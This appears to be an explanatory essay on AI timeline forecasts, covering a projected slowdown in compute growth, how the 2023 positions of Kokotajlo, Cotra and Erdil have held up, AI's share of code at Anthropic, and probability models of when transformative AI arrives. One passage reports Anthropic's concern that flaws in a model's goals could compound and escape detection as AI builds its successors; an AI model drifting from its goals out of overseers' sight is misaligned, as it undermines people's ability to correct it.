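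A commenter objected that some models for proving theorems keep solving more problems when allowed thousands of attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 86.6% of the problems on one benchmark within 1,024 attempts and 88.9% within 8,192. But these results don't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because they weren't compared with the base model's. Nesov thought OpenAI's o1 and o3 very likely had different base models, which would make comparing them a poor test too.

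The extra engineering time in a long slowdown is much more valuable if later training creates new abilities than if it mostly brings out existing ones. In the latter case, engineers might use up the easy gains within a year or two and get little from the remaining years at the same scale.

Recent models have improved too quickly for growth in compute to be the main explanation. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had one of just over five hours. At fivefold annual growth, training compute would have risen 1.4-fold in that time. Based on the relationship between compute and time horizon that Whitfill and his co-authors measured, this would lengthen the time horizon by only 16%. Better methods and later training presumably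 account for much of the rest. The measurement is noisy, though, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Benchmarks and everyday use

Cotra had already shortened her forecast in about early 2025, in a comment under the dialogue. Around the time of the dialogue, she had started a programme to fund tests of AI agents on practical tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected agents to master these tests in two to three years, but when she commented, they seemed on course to do it in a year to a year and a half.

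One commenter thought she was overstating this. In a government evaluation of OpenAI's o1, models failed all ten attempts at almost every cybersecurity task that had taken people more than 40 minutes. Another commenter replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that most people would need much longer.

AI had again been less useful in everyday life than she had hoped. She had expected agents to book flights and reserve restaurants before they could do hour-long programming tasks, but the programming came first. People around her reported productivity gains of 5% to 30%, and she found it hard to see how those would grow to a tenfold gain within a couple of years. She wrote that her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's if good personal assistants had arrived as well.

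Kokotajlo was less troubled by this. In 2021 he had predicted that AI assistants would become really useful only around the start of 2026, a year or two before superintelligence. He expected AI to produce research papers by the end of 2025, but thought they would be full of bugs and mostly unimportant. AI might need another two years to do AI research reliably, which is roughly the kind of fixed delay he had argued for in 2023. He also noted that large new models were arriving more slowly than he had expected and agents were improving faster.

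Slow real-world adoption remained a common reason for longer forecasts. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* cites Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. He said in January 2026 that people were beginning to realise how much inertia would delay full social change. This inertia affects AI companies less, because they can reorganise their own work around their models.

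### How much engineering does AI do at AI companies?

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that company leaders estimate more than 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said in January that the figure was "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026), which seems to have been an exaggeration for the company as a whole.

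The amount of code has also risen steeply. Anthropic (2026) says it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a chart that shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a maximum of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic also switched to a new code review system during the same months, which could have made the typical change larger or smaller.

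Anthropic says the bottleneck in its research has moved from coding to the infrastructure around the code, such as the systems that store, build and test it. The company replaced its code storage system with Scion, and the project shows how people and AI now divide the work. @IT gives the details in *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*.

Seven engineers built Scion and several related tools and completed the move in five months. All seven rated Claude better than themselves at writing code. In one case, Claude rewrote a mostly handwritten program so that it ran four times as fast and used a twentieth of the memory. The engineers made the decisions about overall design and trade-offs, and often had to stop Claude when it broke a core constraint or made something too complicated.

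Even with this much help, the project took five months. Frontier training compute almost doubles in that time if it grows fivefold a year, but rises only 15% if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

Other users divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. People usually made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

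Some parts of building AI may be harder to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. It also warns that such predictions are unreliable, since designing new algorithms seemed fairly safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began to do it.

Cotra thinks AI agents may be able to manage large projects by dividing them up, with some agents acting as managers and assigning pieces to others. Most software projects that take many months consist largely of smaller tasks, so agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a project also rely on a shared understanding of it that nobody writes down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might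 take two months.

#### From writing code to replacing engineers

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. Kokotajlo estimated in mid-2026 that AI made coding at the leading companies about twice as fast. Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported a fourfold speedup, while a METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

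The forecast with his co-authors extrapolates the gain, which is the speedup minus one. Kokotajlo thinks that the gain doubles every five months and that a 20-fold speedup would correspond to an "Automated Coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The time required is

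t = 5 months × log₂(19 / current gain)

| Current speedup | Source | Months until a 20-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | Top of METR's range | 33 |
| 2× | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4× | Survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |

With Kokotajlo's estimate, the milestone would arrive in spring 2028. Training compute would grow about ninefold by then at 3.55-fold a year, so the milestone would need roughly one more order of magnitude of compute and would arrive before the expected slowdown. With METR's figure, it would arrive in spring 2029, when growth may already have slowed. Slower compute growth could then delay it further, because in the full forecasting model the speedup results from growth in effective compute.

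### How the 2023 positions have held up

Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI would soon take over much of the engineering and that AI companies would benefit first. But Cotra was right that a system that appears to do an engineer's job would not immediately make progress ten times faster. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, yet METR estimates that overall progress is only about twice as fast.

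Erdil seems to have been too pessimistic about coding. He thought that AI might be unable to fix slow, complex code even in ten years, but Claude has already done this at Anthropic. He also expected AI to have worse intuitions than people about which research directions were promising, and Anthropic says this is still true.

The dispute over delays has ended up closer to a compromise. In 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and AI research by 2027. According to the update, progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Kokotajlo now adjusts his forecasts by such a ratio, multiplying the time instead of adding a fixed number of years. At 75% of the speed, everything takes a third longer, which is a much smaller increase than the doubling he had applied to his earliest scenario.

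One of his co-authors made an adjustment closer to the additive kind. An earlier version of their model predicted a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone, in December 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

### Time for safety research

Safety researchers also need time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Flags Risks Of Humans Losing Control Over AI Systems* reports Anthropic's concern that small flaws in a model's goals could compound and become harder to detect as AI systems build their successors. The company said that slowing development "to give ourselves more time" would probably be good if it could be done effectively.

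Such proposals have become more specific. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei has published a second essay on pacing frontier AI, with five elements he wants in legislation. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its base models predict text, which could help with pacing. Kokotajlo and his co-authors now simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, partly to estimate the effect of policies that would limit compute for AI development.

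Slower compute growth would give safety researchers more time only if it also slowed the models' progress. If AI systems doing the engineering kept finding large gains on the same chips, new abilities could still arrive faster than researchers could study them. But automating engineering may itself require some safety work. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors thinks the main obstacle to replacing human engineers could become AI's reasoning habits and its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals people give it.

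## Does slower growth later mean that transformative AI comes soon or not for a long time?

A slowdown in compute growth around 2030 would make transformative AI less likely in each later year, without making it more likely before then. Forecasters who think the fast growth before the slowdown will probably be enough to produce transformative AI can largely ignore the slowdown, while those who doubt it may have to make their expected date decades later.

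Suppose that nobody knows how much training compute transformative AI needs, but that each order of magnitude (OOM) has a 10% chance of being enough if the previous ones were not. The chance in a given year then depends on how many OOMs developers get through:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(log₁₀ g)

Here p is the chance of transformative AI per OOM of training compute, and g is the yearly growth factor of that compute. At fivefold growth, training compute rises by 0.70 OOMs a year, and the yearly chance of transformative AI is about 7%. At 1.4-fold growth, compute rises by 0.15 OOMs a year, and the yearly chance is about 1.5%.

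If compute grows fivefold a year from 2027 to 2029 and 1.4-fold a year after that, the most likely single year for transformative AI to arrive is 2027, but the median is 2060. The chance of arrival falls from 6% in 2029 to 1.2% in 2030, and the three fast years together account for only 20% of the probability. Without the slowdown, the median would be 2036.

If each tenfold increase in training compute has a 30% chance of producing transformative AI, the median arrival date is late 2029 whether or not growth slows afterwards. But a slowdown moves the date by which transformative AI is 90% likely to have arrived from 2036 to 2059.

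### What if algorithms keep improving?

The drop is smaller if better algorithms count towards the OOMs. In the table, the chance per OOM is still 10% and the slowdown begins in 2030. In the last two rows, raw compute grows fivefold a year before the slowdown and 1.4-fold a year after it, and algorithms improve threefold a year until the slowdown.

| What grows | Yearly chance, 2027–2029 | Yearly chance after 2029 | Median |
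|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, 5× then 1.4× | 7.1% | 1.5% | 2060 |
| Raw compute, 5× then 2.2× | 7.1% | 3.5% | 2043 |
| Effective compute, algorithms keep their pace | 11.7% | 6.4% | 2034 |
| Effective compute, algorithms slow in proportion | 11.7% | 2.6% | 2042 |

The last two rows start higher because effective compute passes through more OOMs, each with the same 10% chance, so their medians are not strictly comparable with those in the rows above. The fall within each row is more informative. The yearly chance drops by a factor of almost five if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, but by a factor of less than two if it continues at the same pace.

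### "This decade or bust"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He counted about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from compute and another half from algorithms, and expected roughly five OOMs of effective compute in the four years after GPT-4. He also expected gains from turning chatbots into agents. Much of this growth came from changes that companies can make only once, such as raising budgets from millions of dollars to many billions and moving to chips designed for AI. He called the situation "this decade or bust" and expected the coming decade to bring as many OOMs as several later decades combined.

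Aschenbrenner concluded that the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work, should be around the end of this decade. He accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the median year. In the example above, the most likely year comes 33 years before the median, so a forecaster can accept his argument and still expect a long wait.

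Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that AI would probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or start to progress much more slowly. He included the research workforce among the things that can't keep multiplying. Nesov argued that if the pace of scaling falls about threefold in 2027–2029, the yearly chance of crossing a transformative threshold also falls about threefold, provided AI hasn't already crossed it. His newer compute projections imply a smaller drop. If each tenfold increase in compute carries a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, a slowdown from 3.55-fold to 2.2-fold growth per year lowers the yearly chance from 5.6% to 3.5%.

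In *AI Timelines*, Habryka suggested that the compute overhang pushes forecasts of transformative AI towards two extremes. People who think the remaining overhang is enough expect it very soon, and people who think better chips or major new algorithms are needed expect it much later, which leaves less probability in between. He also noted that a small cut in the compute Cotra thought necessary would move a lot of her probability into the period when compute is growing fast.

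This explains part of the spread between the medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for AI that can do 99% of remote jobs. Kokotajlo thought the overhang would probably be enough. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that such AI would arrive during the three or four years of fast spending, or roughly 8% a year. Her median of 13 years implies that the chance averages about 4% a year after the fast spending ends. That drop is much smaller than compute growth of 1.4-fold a year would imply on its own.

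Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that AI would take more than 75 years to automate remote work, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. He doubted that scaling would be enough and saw no other clear path.

### Is the chance spread evenly?

The example assumes that every OOM has the same chance of being enough. Kokotajlo once believed that AGI might need at least 100 trillion parameters, trained at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That takes

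6 × 1e14 × 2e15 = 1.2e30 FLOP

or six times GPT-6 scale. If the largest training run reaches 2e29 FLOP at the end of 2031 and compute keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, a run of that size becomes possible in early 2034. For someone who still held this view, the most likely years would come after the slowdown began.

Kokotajlo had dropped the view by 2023 because he no longer put much weight on comparisons with the size of the human brain. If transformative AI instead needs close to the amount of compute companies already have, most of the chance of reaching it falls in the next year or two, and growth in the 2030s hardly matters. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which case is true, so a flat 10% is best read as an illustration.

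### Will scale supply the missing abilities?

More compute may not produce everything that transformative AI needs. In 2023, Cotra and Erdil both doubted that models would soon transfer skills to very unfamiliar situations the way people do. One proposed test was to train a system on platform and adventure games, then give it its first shooting game. Erdil said he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if the system played decently after an hour.

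If an ability like this depends on a new idea, the chance of finding it in a given year depends on how much research people and AI systems do. That chance would fall less than compute growth does, or not at all. Kokotajlo has also suggested that a late breakthrough could have very fast effects, because companies would by then have built up enormous amounts of compute to apply it.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) finds AI much worse at messy work than at well-specified tasks. He describes an AI that managed a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On a new benchmark of month-long office projects, the best model fully completed about 3% of the projects.

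In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar objection, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research there are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest. According to Naam, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those trends or the *AI 2027* scenario projected. If so, the dates in forecasts based on benchmarks are too early, however fast compute grows.

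But people have often said that AI needed some missing ability that turned out to be unnecessary. In October 2025 many experts thought AI agents would need continual learning, meaning the ability to keep learning on the job, before they became useful. Two months later programmers were handing agents whole projects, although as far as Wiblin could tell nobody had solved continual learning. He thinks more compute and reinforcement learning made errors at each step rare enough for long tasks to succeed.

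### Can software improve without waiting for chips?

A feedback loop in software would weaken the argument most, because progress could then speed up while compute growth slowed. In 2023, Kokotajlo guessed that even if hardware stopped improving, AI research would still accelerate rapidly, though somewhat less rapidly than otherwise.

If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled, effective compute there may be growing about 144-fold a year. At the example's 10% per OOM, that gives a 20% chance of transformative AI each year. After growth in raw compute fell to 1.4-fold a year, the yearly chance would be 16% if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and about 5% if they slowed in proportion.

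AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how likely such a loop is. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their coauthors think it would depend mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In 38% of their simulations, improvements in taste alone, with no extra compute or better coding, make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so continued acceleration needs other inputs, including compute.

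Wiblin is similarly unsure. He thinks that if a company replaced all its researchers with AI, progress might only be twice as fast, because experiments would still need chips, or it might be 10 or 20 times as fast. He thinks the supply of chips will limit growth in training compute in 2030. Unless AI has unlocked something new by then, he expects slower progress and "a bit more of a slog".

### Broad timelines

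The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a wide range of dates without using compute. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, he argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Many of those experts also have wide ranges. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

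This distribution resembles the early peak and long tail of the compute argument, but its shape alone is weak evidence for a slowdown. Suppose that in every year transformative AI hasn't yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving. The distribution would still have a long tail, because AI is less likely to remain undeveloped with each passing year. The better test is whether that yearly chance falls over time.

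In Ord's forecast, the yearly chance of transformative AI rises before it falls. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives in the next five years, or 4.4% a year. His median then implies about 6.5% a year from 2031 to 2038, when compute is likely to be growing more slowly. After that, the yearly chance falls to an average of about 2%. Ord does not discuss a compute slowdown, and adding one would presumably shift some of his probability from the 2030s to later decades.

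Kokotajlo's forecast from the same period fits the compute argument better. Ord reports that Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current US presidential term, a 35% chance that it would arrive during the next and a 13% chance for the one after. If it hasn't arrived by January 2029, these figures imply a 49% chance that it arrives in the term starting then. If it hasn't arrived by January 2033, the chance for the following term is modestly lower, at 35%.

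Because the timing is uncertain, Ord concludes that people should prepare for AI that arrives before they are ready, but shouldn't give up on slow projects. For example, a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value, because he thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project includes slower growth in compute in its model. The December 2025 version put the "superhuman coder" milestone in December 2031, five years later than one version of the model behind *AI 2027*. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years. Another year came from treating compute for experiments as an input to research, which the older model did not include. About two came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone.

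A one-year delay is small compared with the decades in the first example. In most of the simulations, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software. The median case also reaches the milestone before compute has been growing slowly for long.

The slowdown has a larger effect on the later dates in a forecast. Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, was mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that delays spread the forecast over more years partly because compute and staff grow more slowly later on. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI in 2050.

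Forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though this estimate doesn't account for the slower growth in compute and staff that they expected. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

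In August the AI Futures Project estimated the date from time horizons, coding speedups and company revenue, and got similar answers from all three. It still used the compute projections from December, though co-author Brendan Halstead now expected more spending than they assumed. Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That is about 24% a year before 2030 and 13% a year over the next five years, so here too the yearly chance falls by about half.

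METR's report on Anthropic caused a much larger revision in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. The term refers roughly to AI researchers that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

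The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to the 2023 definition of transformative AI, will arrive before 2028. A slowdown in compute growth around 2029 hardly affects forecasts this early. It would matter mainly if 2027 and 2028 passed without the expected breakthrough.

### How the 2023 participants have moved

Erdil has moved steadily towards earlier dates. In about early 2025, he cut his median estimate of the time until remote work is automated from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He did not shorten it further because he thought progress in abilities such as staying coherent over long tasks was roughly on trend. Ord gives Erdil's more recent median as 2045.

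Cotra's 2020 report on compute had a median of 2050 for transformative AI, and by the 2023 dialogue her median was 2036. In early 2025 she said her forecast was close to that of a commenter who placed himself halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's. Their 2023 medians were 13 and 4 years away, and halfway between those on a ratio scale is about seven years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing what the evidence would imply if taken at face value, and did not present it as her median.

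Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and then earlier again. In 2023 and in early 2025, his forecast was 2027. By March 2026, his median for AI at the level of top human experts was 2030. In November, he said that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably happen in 2027.

Other forecasters have changed their forecasts less. Wiblin said in July that the evidence from 2026 had shortened his by about a year. He found fully automated AI research in 2028 plausible, but also a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded the same month, Ord still thought that transformative AI was likely a decade away and that AI self-improvement might not work. Both spoke before METR's report. Zvi, who wrote after it, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised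 but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
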